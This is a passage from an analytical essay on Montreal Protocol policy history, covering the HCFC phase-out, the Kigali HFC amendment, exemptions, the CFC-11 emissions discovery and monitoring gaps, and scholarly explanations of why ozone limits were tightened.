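| 2025 | 99.5% | 99.5% | Freeze | 67.5% |
| 2030 | End | End | Freeze | 97.5% on average |
| 2040 | End | End | End | End |

Developed countries gave up very little consumption. Their only new consumption limit was ten percentage points lower than the old one for five years, a total of half of one year's baseline. They also had to cut production in the same steps, whereas the old rules had only required them to stabilise it by 2004. Developing countries kept their final date of 2040, but nearly everything before it changed. From 2016 to 2039 the old schedule would have allowed them a total of 24 times their 2015 consumption. The new one allows 8.7 times their 2009–10 average, which is 64 per cent less even if their use had stopped growing in 2010.

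Developing countries could still raise their allowance by using more HCFCs before the end of 2010, since the baseline years were in the future. But the old rule would have rewarded growth until 2015.

In return, the Parties decided that money from the Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient" to cover all agreed extra costs. They told the Fund to give priority to projects that replaced the most ozone-depleting HCFCs first and used substitutes with less effect on the climate. Greenpeace had asked them in Montreal to prevent a move to HFCs with high warming potentials, but the decision only encouraged countries to choose climate-friendly alternatives and did not prohibit switching to HFCs.

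The small amounts of HCFCs still allowed for repairing old equipment were due for review in 2015 and 2025. UNEP records that the Parties referred back to these provisions when they adjusted the HCFC limits again in 2018. A commitment to review one limit in a set year is narrower than the general review, but governments may find it harder to ignore.

### HFCs and the second Velders paper

HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine. Andersen and colleagues point out that they may affect ozone slightly by changing temperatures in the stratosphere, but the effect is too small to justify controlling them under an ozone treaty. The Parties had to decide whether to use the treaty against a harm it was not designed to prevent.

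In June 2009, Velders and his colleagues published a second paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used population and economic growth to project demand for refrigeration, air conditioning and foams, and assumed that developing countries would replace HCFCs with HFCs much as developed countries had. Their projections included the faster HCFC phase-out agreed in 2007, which would create demand for substitutes sooner.

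On these assumptions, HFC emissions would reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050, with developing countries emitting up to nine times as much as developed ones. HFC emissions would then equal 9 to 19 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions if those continued to grow unchecked. If governments instead cut carbon dioxide emissions enough to stabilise the atmospheric concentration at 450 parts per million, HFCs would equal 28 to 45 per cent of the remaining carbon dioxide emissions and would offset much of the benefit of those cuts.

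The 2005 joint report had covered in detail only the years up to 2015, when HFCs still seemed minor. The new projection covered the decades in which the growth would become serious. It was much less certain, because it assumed that users would keep choosing HFCs over better alternatives for forty years. The European Union had already adopted a directive in 2006 to remove the strongest HFCs from car air conditioners, and chemical companies were announcing replacements. The projection is best read as what might happen if governments did nothing.

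Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states threatened by rising seas, proposed the first HFC amendment in the spring of 2009, some weeks before this paper appeared. They may have known its results already, but the paper cannot have been the only source of the idea, so Andersen and colleagues oversimplify when they call it the motivation for the Kigali Amendment. The United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint proposal in September, and IGSD, an American institute that campaigned for the amendment, publicised the projections on the same day.

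### Seven years of disagreement

The Parties took until October 2016 to agree. The first obstacle was the ozone treaty's mandate, because India, China and several other developing countries argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, since the Kyoto Protocol already covered them. Supporters of an amendment replied that the ozone treaty had created much of the demand for HFCs by phasing out the chemicals they replaced. The ozone treaty also had expert committees on each use and a fund to pay for conversions. The Kyoto Protocol set targets only for developed countries and only for emissions, so a country could meet its target without cutting HFCs.

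Both sides had reasonable arguments, and the final text kept HFCs under the climate treaties while adding them to the Montreal Protocol, which limits their production and consumption. Governments still report HFC emissions under the climate treaties.

Further research did not settle the argument quickly. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, summarised in IGSD's *Reducing Production of Super Greenhouse Gas Under Montreal Protocol* (2012), Velders and another team of scientists argued that substitutes with low climate impact were already available and that the Protocol could substantially eliminate HFC emissions. China agreed in 2013 to work with the United States on an HFC phase-down, and India made its own proposal, with late dates, in 2015. By then the dispute had largely moved from whether the treaty could cover HFCs to when and on what terms. In Dubai in November 2015, the Parties agreed to work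 towards an amendment the following year.

Countries with very hot climates had a technical objection. Air conditioners are less efficient in extreme heat, and many low-warming coolants are flammable, so safety standards limit how much of them a unit may contain. In 2014 and again in 2015, the Parties asked the technology panel to report on alternatives, including their performance at high temperatures. The panel reviewed the alternatives for each use and compared scenarios in which manufacturers began to convert in 2020 or 2025. It could then show governments how much extra HFC demand a delay would cause, much as the scientific panel had shown the effect of delay on equivalent chlorine.

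These reports helped narrow a general objection. The Parties exempted certain equipment in hot countries where no suitable alternative existed, and they promised some flexibility where the HCFC and HFC schedules conflicted. In Kigali they also asked the technology panel to examine the safety standards. The panel found that the main international working group on air conditioners had 30 participants from developed countries but only two from developing countries, which had to make most of the coming changes.

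The third dispute was over money. Sixteen donor countries offered $27 million for early work, on condition that the Parties agreed an ambitious amendment with an early freeze. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that followed the negotiations, gives this figure in *Building a Strong Foundation for Continued Success* (2017). The technology panel estimated that the Fund's ordinary budget for 2018–2020 would need to be far larger, between $603 million and $759 million, but only 4 to 6 per cent of that was to prepare for the HFC limits. The expensive conversions would come later, so in 2016 developing countries had to rely mainly on the Fund's record and on promises.

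### What the Parties agreed in Kigali

The Kigali Amendment, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), reduces HFCs without eliminating them. It divides developing countries into two groups, the second made up of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states.

| Parties | Baseline years for HFCs | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
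| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developed | 2011–2013 | 10% in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Article 5, first group | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Article 5, second group | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet states have slightly easier first steps. Each baseline also includes part of the country's HCFC allowance, 15 per cent for most developed countries and 65 per cent for developing ones, to leave room for users still switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

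According to EIA, at least 80 developing countries had wanted to freeze HFCs in 2021, and all of them ended up in the first group, with a freeze in 2024. The countries that wanted more time got a separate, slower schedule instead of blocking the agreement. This more flexible version of the old ten-year delay has a similar weakness, because the second group's baseline years came eight to ten years after the agreement and its members could increase their allowance by using more HFCs in the meantime.

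EIA estimates that the amendment would avoid emissions of more than 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 if countries carry it out in full. The scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that the HFC limits would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, compared with a world without HFC controls. National laws such as the European directive would have avoided some of that warming anyway, so the amendment's own contribution is probably smaller.

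### How much the four-year cycle contributed

The table separates the scheduled assessments from reports that the Parties requested and from papers that nobody in the treaty had commissioned.

| Decision | Scheduled assessments | Requested or interim reports | Outside papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna 1995, Montreal 1997 | 1994 | Technology panel's annual updates | None prominent |
| Beijing 1999 | 1998 | None prominent | None prominent |
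| Montreal 2007 | 2006 | Joint report of 2005; technology panel's HCFC report | Velders and colleagues, 2007 |
| Kigali 2016 | 2014 | Technology panel's reports on alternatives, requested in 2014 and 2015 | Velders and colleagues, 2009 and 2012 |

In the 1990s the Parties' decisions followed the scheduled reports fairly closely, but after that the schedule alone explains much less. The assessments of 2002 and 2010 led to no tighter limits, and the Parties made no major change in the eight years before 2007 or the nine years before Kigali. Kigali did not legally need an Article 6 assessment, because that condition applies to adjustments and controlling HFCs required an amendment.

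The cycle still helped indirectly. It kept expert groups in place, so the Parties could send the technology panel a specific question and expect an answer within about a year. It brought together most of the people who wrote the first Velders paper. It also allowed outside findings to enter the official record. In its 2014 assessment, the scientific panel warned that HFC emissions could reach as much as 8.8 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the same upper figure that Velders and colleagues had published five years earlier.

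A shorter assessment cycle would probably not have brought the Kigali Amendment forward by much. The 2009 projections appeared only a year before the next scheduled assessment, and the Parties then argued for seven years. A fixed interval guarantees that governments receive a current account of the problem, but the later, harder decisions also required answers to narrower questions and money for the countries that would have to make the cuts.

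## Handling exemptions, surprises and findings that no one acts on

A chemical can still reach the air after its phase-out date, because governments can ask for exemptions and factories can produce in secret. The panels can also report a harm that no limit covers. One warning sign is exempted tonnage that stops shrinking each year, which means the exemption has become a loophole. The sign of secret production is more gas in the air than countries' reports account for. A harm is being neglected when the panels keep reporting it and the Parties set no limit.

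### Essential uses

When the Parties moved the CFC phase-out forward to 1996, they agreed a test for exceptions. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. Even then, a country may make or import new supplies only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

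A government seeking an exemption nominates the use to the Secretariat at least nine months before the Parties meet, according to TEAP's handbook for applicants. The technical options committee for that use checks the claim, and TEAP recommends whether to grant the exemption. The working group of all the Parties discusses the recommendation in the middle of the year, and the Meeting of the Parties then authorises a fixed quantity for a named year.

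The main exemption was for asthma inhalers. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), records that the agency allocated 1,820.48 tonnes of CFCs to inhaler makers for 2005, nine years after the phase-out. By then the Parties had begun to attach conditions. In 2003 they decided that, from their seventeenth meeting in 2005, they would authorise no CFCs for a developed country that had not submitted a plan to end its use of CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug. The Ozone Secretariat quotes the rule in a later paper for the Parties.

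Governments had been able to repeat each year, truthfully, that patients still needed the inhalers, but the condition also required them to explain how that need would end. The exemptions did decline, though slowly. In the decision for 2014, which UNEP reproduces, the Parties welcomed Russia's statement that it would submit no nominations after that year. Companies were developing new inhalers anyway, so the planning rule does not fully explain the decline.

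### Critical uses of methyl bromide

The Parties wrote a looser test for methyl bromide, the farm fumigant that developed countries were to give up in 2005. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, from 1997, makes a use "critical" if the nominating government determines that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. This test accepted market harm as grounds for an exemption, whereas an inhaler had to serve health, safety or the functioning of society. The government that wanted the exemption also made the first judgement on whether its own growers qualified.

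The rest of the procedure follows the one for essential uses. In 2001 the Parties asked for a nominations handbook that used the same timetable, and TEAP prepared it with its methyl bromide committee. The committee reviews each nomination crop by crop. An exemption lasts one year, so growers have to apply again for the next.

The Parties could not agree on the first amounts, for 2005, at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in Montreal the following March. For that year, the first of the phase-out, the United States had asked for 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption, more than the 30 per cent that the ordinary limits allowed it in 2003 and 2004. The Parties granted about 35 per cent but capped new production and imports at 30 per cent, with the rest to come from stocks, so the American limit on new supplies did not fall in the first year.

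The table shows American requests and the amounts the Parties authorised, taken from the technology panel's exemption records. The figures include later additions and are rounded to the nearest hundred tonnes.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Authorised (tonnes) | Authorised, as share of 1991 consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 10,800 | 9,600 | 37% |
| 2007 | 7,400 | 6,700 | 26% |
| 2009 | 5,000 | 4,300 | 17% |
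| 2011 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 8% |
| 2013 | 700 | 600 | 2% |
| 2016 | 200 | 200 | 1% |

In 2005 the United States accounted for about three-fifths of the methyl bromide authorised for developed countries. Weighted by the treaty's ozone-depleting potentials, its methyl bromide exemption was roughly three times as harmful as its CFC exemption for inhalers that year (9,600 × 0.6 = 5,760, against about 1,820).

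The Parties never cut an American request by more than about a fifth, so most of the decline came from smaller requests. The American government's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the reduction to alternatives coming onto the market and "other factors". That request still covered 15 crops or uses, including tomatoes, strawberries and peppers. The annual review may have had an indirect effect, because a grower who must justify the chemical every year has some reason to try something else, but the table cannot isolate that effect.

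### The dispute over the methyl bromide committee

The committee had to decide whether an alternative that worked in one field would work in another with different soil, pests and weather, and whether a farmer could afford it. An electronics firm could test a new solvent on a production line and get much the same result in any country. No test on a farm gave results that applied as widely, so the committee's judgement was much easier to dispute.

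Brian Gareau, an American sociologist who studied the negotiations, describes in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) how American delegates and growers challenged the committee's expertise when it recommended less than they wanted. He sees this as part of a wider change in the treaty. In the 1980s governments acted against CFCs before they had full proof of harm. He argues that twenty years later they let the profits of one American industry, above all California's strawberry growers, determine how long everyone else had to wait.

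The Parties responded to the dispute by reviewing the committee's procedures in 2004. In a background paper, the Ozone Secretariat counted 12 members from Article 5 countries and 27 from others, and suggested that governments consider a better balance. Under the new working rules, which UNEP reproduces, the committee and applicants were to exchange information openly. If a government still had not supplied enough evidence, the committee was to classify the nomination as "unable to assess" and explain exactly what was missing.

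That last rule spared the committee from guessing and ensured that an applicant who was turned down learned why. It also rightly put the burden of proof on the government that wanted an exception, which had to produce the data. The rules did not change the looser test that had caused much of the trouble.

Stocks also caused conflict. *Decision IX/6* allows new production only if existing stocks are insufficient, yet the American rules in EPA (2006) and EPA (2009) let companies make new methyl bromide while selling old inventory. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued, arguing that the agency had authorised more than the Parties' decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American courts could not enforce such decisions as law. Unlike an adjustment, which changes the treaty itself, the conditions on an exemption depended, at least in the United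 States, on the government's willingness to respect them.

Gareau's criticism holds up well for the early years. From 2005 to 2009 the American exemptions added up to about 133 per cent of one year's consumption at the 1991 rate. The earlier phase-out agreed in 1997 had been meant to save 440 per cent between 1999 and 2009, so for the United States the exemptions returned up to three-tenths of the gain. (Growers may not have used everything the Parties authorised.)

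Capture by growers explains the treaty's direction less well. EPA said after the 2010 round that the programme had "cushioned the U.S. transition" and that it planned four more years of exemptions, to 2014. The exemptions ran two years past that plan, but by then the amounts were small. If growers had simply captured the procedure, the tonnage would have stayed high. Other countries took longer to finish, and the committee was still evaluating nominations in May 2024, according to TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024).

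The larger gap is the use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of traded goods, which the Parties never limited. No government has to nominate this use or show that it is shrinking, and it now accounts for far more methyl bromide than all the critical uses together.

### CFC-11 that nobody had reported

With an exemption, the Parties at least know who is using the chemical. The Protocol's ordinary controls rely on reports from governments, and a factory that hides its production from its own government will not appear in those reports. Atmospheric measurements are the only independent check.

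Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of a gas from two quantities:

Emissions = amount destroyed in the year + change in the amount in the atmosphere

CFC-11 lasts about half a century on average, so the atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent each year. With few new emissions, the amount in the atmosphere should fall steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (*Nature*, 2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, or 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

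The finding was less simple than the equation suggests. If winds carry less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere for a few years, more of it stays near the ground, which can look like new emissions. Old foam and refrigerators also leak. But CFC-11 levels had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to arrive together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old equipment could have produced the same result only if they had suddenly increased, and nobody could explain why they would.

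The Parties discussed the news within two months. It took up much of their working group's July meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018). Meanwhile, the campaign group EIA had sent investigators to Chinese makers of polyurethane foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. Companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

Locating the emissions independently took another year. Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, lie downwind of eastern China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to trace each burst of CFC-11 back along its path, then worked out which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (*Nature*, 2019) reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more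 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, the Parties had asked the scientific panel to report on the size and origin of the increase, and the technology panel to work out which kinds of production or use could have caused it. The technology panel's contribution mattered because foam traps most of the gas used to make it. If a factory blows foam with 100 tonnes of CFC-11, only part of that escapes at once and the rest leaks out over decades. The secret production must therefore have been considerably larger than the extra emissions, and the gas still trapped in the foam will do more damage as it leaks out.

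In a second *Nature* paper, published in 2021, Montzka and colleagues found that the world emitted 18,000 tonnes less CFC-11 in 2019 than in 2018, which brought emissions back to about their 2008–2012 level. A companion paper by Sunyoung Park and colleagues attributed around 60 per cent of the decline to eastern China, with a wide margin of error. Montzka and colleagues estimated that the episode had left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11 in foam and other products. EIA (2021) complained that this range left the scale of the problem unknown.

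Emissions fell within about a year of the first paper reporting the violation, before any Party had faced a penalty, presumably because China tightened enforcement once the evidence was public. Detection took five or six years, since the rise began after 2012 and the paper appeared in 2018. No scheduled assessment would have caught the factories without measurements that NOAA and others were making for their own research.

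### What the monitoring network cannot see

Finding the illegal factories was partly luck, because they stood upwind of two good stations. The global network can detect extra CFC-11 from anywhere, but it can locate a source only if a station is close enough to record distinct bursts from it. In 2019 it could not locate sources in much of Africa, South America, the Middle East and southern Asia. Rigby and colleagues could not say where roughly the other half of the increase came from, and some of it may have come from those regions.

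The Parties have been slow to close the gaps. In 2024 they decided to evaluate possible sites for new stations, and the first decision in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) continues that evaluation. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* notes that the discussions have gone on for several years. A new station is easy to postpone because it needs trained staff and steady funding for decades, and most of the time it will find nothing wrong.

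A similar discrepancy has lasted much longer for HFC-23, the waste gas from making HCFC-22. Governments report far lower emissions than scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. NRDC's *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More* (2024) treats the gap as one of the main issues of that year's meeting. According to IISD, the Parties changed the reporting forms there and encouraged research on the sources. In 2025 they asked for more analysis. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the gap remained when they met again in November 2026.

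HFC-23 is harder to deal with than CFC-11 because its presence does not prove that anyone broke the law. Any CFC-11 factory was illegal, so finding one was proof of a violation. But a plant that makes HCFC-22 for permitted uses is legal, even though it produces HFC-23 as a waste gas, and is in violation only if it destroys less of that gas than its operator reports. Measurements taken downwind of several plants may show that their combined reports are wrong without showing which plant's report is at fault.

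The Parties can penalize a country that they formally find in breach. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's rights to trade in HCFCs with other Parties, the first time they had done so, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Such a penalty requires a named country and an agreed figure, which the network still cannot supply for much of the world.

### Harms without a limit

Nobody disputes that nitrous oxide, short-lived chlorinated chemicals and emissions from feedstocks deplete ozone. The scientific panel described all three in its 2022 assessment, and the Parties already knew about them.

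Nitrous oxide comes mostly from fertilised soil and manure, with a smaller share from chemical plants. Kilogram for kilogram, it does about a sixtieth as much harm to ozone as CFC-11, but people release millions of tonnes a year. A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann calculated in *Science* in 2009 that it was the most important ozone-depleting emission of the time. In 2022 the scientific panel estimated that human emissions of nitrous oxide in 2020, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, were more than twice those of all CFCs.

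The Protocol's usual method, counting production and trade, would miss most nitrous oxide. A limit on farms would need a different kind of measurement and would affect food production in every country. The chemical plants, however, are few and large, and can destroy the gas with existing equipment. The Parties could have asked the technology panel to assess the plants alone.

In July 2026, Lesotho proposed asking the scientific and technology panels for information on nitrous oxide. It argued that nitrous oxide was the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty, although short-lived ozone-depleting chemicals are outside it too. Lesotho withdrew the proposal later that week and said it might return to it. The request would not have committed anyone to a limit, but dropping it delayed the Parties in learning what a limit would cost.

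Short-lived chlorinated chemicals such as dichloromethane, a solvent and paint stripper, break down within about six months. In 1987, the treaty's negotiators could reasonably assume that little of these chemicals would reach the stratosphere. Emissions have since grown, largely in Asia, where strong updraughts can lift the chemicals before they decay. The treaty's accounting depends on a single ozone-depleting potential for each chemical, but a kilogram emitted in Asia does more harm than a kilogram emitted in northern Europe, so no single value describes these chemicals well.

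The scientific panel judged in 2022 that, because dichloromethane is short-lived, ending its emissions would quickly reverse the ozone loss they cause, much as the early cuts in methyl chloroform brought down total chlorine in the 1990s. So far the Parties have asked for more information. They took a decision on short-lived substances in 2023, and in 2024 they asked the scientific and technology panels for an update on the most widely used ones.

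**Feedstocks** are controlled chemicals that factories turn into something else, such as plastics or HFCs. The treaty subtracts them from calculated production, on the assumption that the process uses them up. Some of the gas escapes, however, and these emissions grow as the industry does. In a 2025 briefing, which the trade publication Refindustry summarised, EIA pointed to record production of CFCs and HCFC-22 for feedstock use and called on governments to reconsider the exemption.

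Unlike an essential or critical use, a feedstock use needs no nomination, yearly review or proof that alternatives are lacking, so the chemical industry can expand it without asking for approval. The 2022 assessment expected a gain of almost four years from stopping the leaks, which is more than many earlier proposals could offer. In 2024 the Parties adopted a decision on minimising the emissions. They tried to go further a year later, but the negotiating group "could not reach agreement" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

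The inaction on nitrous oxide is defensible, because the climate treaties also cover it as a greenhouse gas and a government might sensibly prefer to regulate farms only once. Inaction on feedstocks is harder to defend, because the sources are factories of the kind the Protocol has regulated since 1987, and the technology panel already has a committee for the chemical industry.

### The assessments and the meeting of 2026

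The next scheduled reports could put new pressure on governments, though NOAA has so far released only the executive summary of the scientific panel's report. In a November 2025 preview of its work, the panel told the Parties that chlorine and bromine from controlled chemicals were still declining and that feedstock production had increased. It also reported that HFC emissions in 2024 caused more warming than emissions of all ozone-depleting substances combined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025).

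The Parties met in Kigali from 2 November 2026. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that fourteen civil society groups urged them to act on nitrous oxide, short-lived substances and emissions from chemical production. But the meeting's main decision was a $695 million budget for the Multilateral Fund, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous three-year budget was $965 million.

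The smaller budget also affects the monitoring gaps. The technology panel had included regional atmospheric monitoring in its estimate of what developing countries needed, and allAfrica reported during the talks that even the low end of the panel's revised range was $1.23 billion. The budget is little more than half of that, so new stations will have to compete for money with the conversion of factories that face binding deadlines, and a country breaches the treaty by missing an HFC limit but not by lacking a monitoring station.

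## Judging whether the assessments caused the tightening

The panels have reported on nitrous oxide and feedstock emissions for years, and the Parties still have no limit on either, so a clear finding is not enough to produce one. It is harder to tell whether the limits the Parties did adopt depended on the reports. The Parties meet every year and the panels report every few years, so almost any decision would have followed a report. If the assessments caused the tightening, the limits would have been weaker or the dates later without them. That can't be tested directly, but scholars have offered at least five explanations for the tightening, which differ on who should have moved first and why.

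### Five explanations

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gives most of the credit to an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials in several countries who pushed for limits on CFCs. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and sometimes controlled the channels through which decisions passed. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. He thinks this community mattered most through its influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because that influence changed the situation for every other government and firm. If he is right, the people closest to the scientists should have changed position first, soon after new findings, even when the commercial case for change had not improved.

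Edward Parson credits scientific and technical advice with different effects. The National Research Council cites him in saying that the 1985 scientific assessment ended ten years of deadlock. Parson argues that after 1987 the technology panel sped up the cuts because its members kept finding reductions beyond those the treaty required. If he is right, we would expect the Parties to have changed the dates for cuts when the panel changed its judgement of what was feasible.

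Robert Falkner, who studies business in international politics, points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. Firms chose which chemicals to develop and how quickly, and so determined what governments could regard as possible. Falkner calls this "technological power". He does not claim that firms controlled the treaty, since the producers lost a business they had defended for more than ten years, and producers and users often wanted different things. But if his account is right, treaty dates should have followed companies' commitments, and limits should have been weakest where producers had just invested.

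The economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to ask why countries joined the Protocol. Each country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so a treaty has to make joining worthwhile. The Protocol did this partly through trade restrictions. Article 4 barred Parties from importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later from exporting to them. It extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out had fewer partners to trade with, and a country that joined had less reason to fear that its factories would move abroad. The Multilateral Fund then covered developing countries' extra costs. Barrett also argues that the benefits to rich countries were so large relative to the costs that some would have gained by acting alone.

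DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, also points to pressure from American law. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, and stricter rules looked likely. American firms preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too. DeSombre thinks it was partly luck that some of the main producers of the old chemicals also invented their replacements. If incentives like these explain the tightening, we would expect governments to have joined when trade and money made it worthwhile, and to have tightened the limits when costs fell. The panels would have done little more than record the change.

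Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) questions the division between science and interests, because governments and firms learn what their interests are partly from how experts and officials describe a problem. The same model can produce a forecast that ozone will fall by a few per cent, within wide margins of error, which makes delay seem reasonable, or a graph of chlorine accumulating for a century, which makes delay seem reckless. Litfin would therefore expect policy to change when the description changed, sometimes without much new evidence.

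Public alarm is a less likely cause of the tightening, at least in the United States. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in a poll taken around the start of 1988.

### DuPont in March 1988

The best place to compare these explanations is a period of three weeks in which DuPont took two opposite positions.

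In June 1987 a NASA scientist reported that satellites had detected a 4 per cent loss of ozone over seven years. NASA sponsored an international group, the Ozone Trends Panel, to review the claim, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). The panel had not finished when governments signed the Protocol that September. The table combines dates from NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, Falkner and the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

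| Date in 1988 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 February | Three US senators challenge DuPont to keep its promise from the 1970s to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful |
| 4 March | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replies that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" |
| By 15 March | The Senate approves the Montreal Protocol unanimously |
| 15 March | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over the Northern Hemisphere |
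| 24 March | DuPont adopts the goal of phasing out CFCs completely, but gives no date |

Most of the commercial reasons for DuPont's decision already existed on 4 March. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and had revived the programme in 1986. Pielke notes that it had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute for CFC-12, in 1980. Congress was already considering stricter limits, and the senators had sent their letter. The main new element was the panel's report, which Heckert called "important new information". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's own analysis now indicated that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Protocol, even if the cuts took full effect in five years instead of ten.

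So the report probably explains when DuPont decided to give up CFCs, but it does not explain why the company chose to. Falkner argues that DuPont could have kept insisting, as most users did, that a 50 per cent cut was a reasonable precaution. The panel had recommended no policy. Grundmann (2018), citing Litfin, writes in *Ozone and climate governance* that the panel had agreed that ozone was declining but not on the cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that the panel held CFCs "probably" responsible, which still left a producer room to argue. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, at below-average margins, and the head of its Freon division saw "a billion-pound market" for alternatives. A company with a weaker research programme would have had more reason to keep defending CFCs.

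Nine days is also a short time to decide to abandon a product that earned $600 million a year, so the managers may well have had a plan ready before the panel reported. And a company would rather say it followed the science than say three senators embarrassed it. DuPont's officials denied the letter had affected the decision, yet when they visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

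Other producers had access to the same findings but took longer to respond. Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut. CFCs provided about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was moving out of bulk chemicals anyway. Haas's account can explain why producers began to change their positions after the panel reported, but Falkner's is needed to explain why some took so much longer than others.

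The episode is weaker evidence about the Protocol's own reviews than it first appears, because the Ozone Trends Panel was not one of the Article 6 panels. NASA set it up before the treaty existed, and it reported seven months before UNEP organised the treaty's panels. NOAA lists its report in the same series as the 1985 and 1989 assessments, so the episode is reasonable evidence for the value of joint scientific assessments in general, but not for the value of scheduling them every four years.

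The events of 1987 and 1988 suggest why governments might want a panel. Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, write that the 1987 negotiators did not take the preliminary findings of global ozone loss into account. After an international panel checked the record, the largest producer changed its policy within days. By September, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency was citing the panel in calling for cuts beyond the Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Ozone loss was much harder to ignore in 1988 than in 1987, but the comparison is imperfect because the panel had also gathered new evidence and governments had signed a treaty in the meantime.

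### Cuts that ran ahead of the deadlines

Many companies cut CFCs much faster than the law required, which would not be expected if treaty limits had forced them to act. In April 1988, before the Protocol was in force, 15 companies that used CFCs in foam food packaging promised to convert by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. At the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. World consumption of CFC-113, the solvent used to clean circuit boards, fell 54 per cent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. The London schedule did not require developed countries to halve their CFC consumption until 1995.

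In the oddest case, a little later, the US government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for a year longer than the company had planned. DuPont had intended to stop in 1994, before the treaty required it to, but American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that ran on CFCs.

Parson admits that private cuts were so far ahead of the legal requirements that the regulations almost seemed superfluous. But a company planning a new factory has to consider the law it expects in five or ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that in August 1988 a Senate committee had a bill before it that would have required a 95 per cent phase-out by 1996. At least one CFC user was openly hoping that nobody would toughen the Protocol. Firms may therefore have cut further than the 1987 limits required because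 they expected stricter ones.

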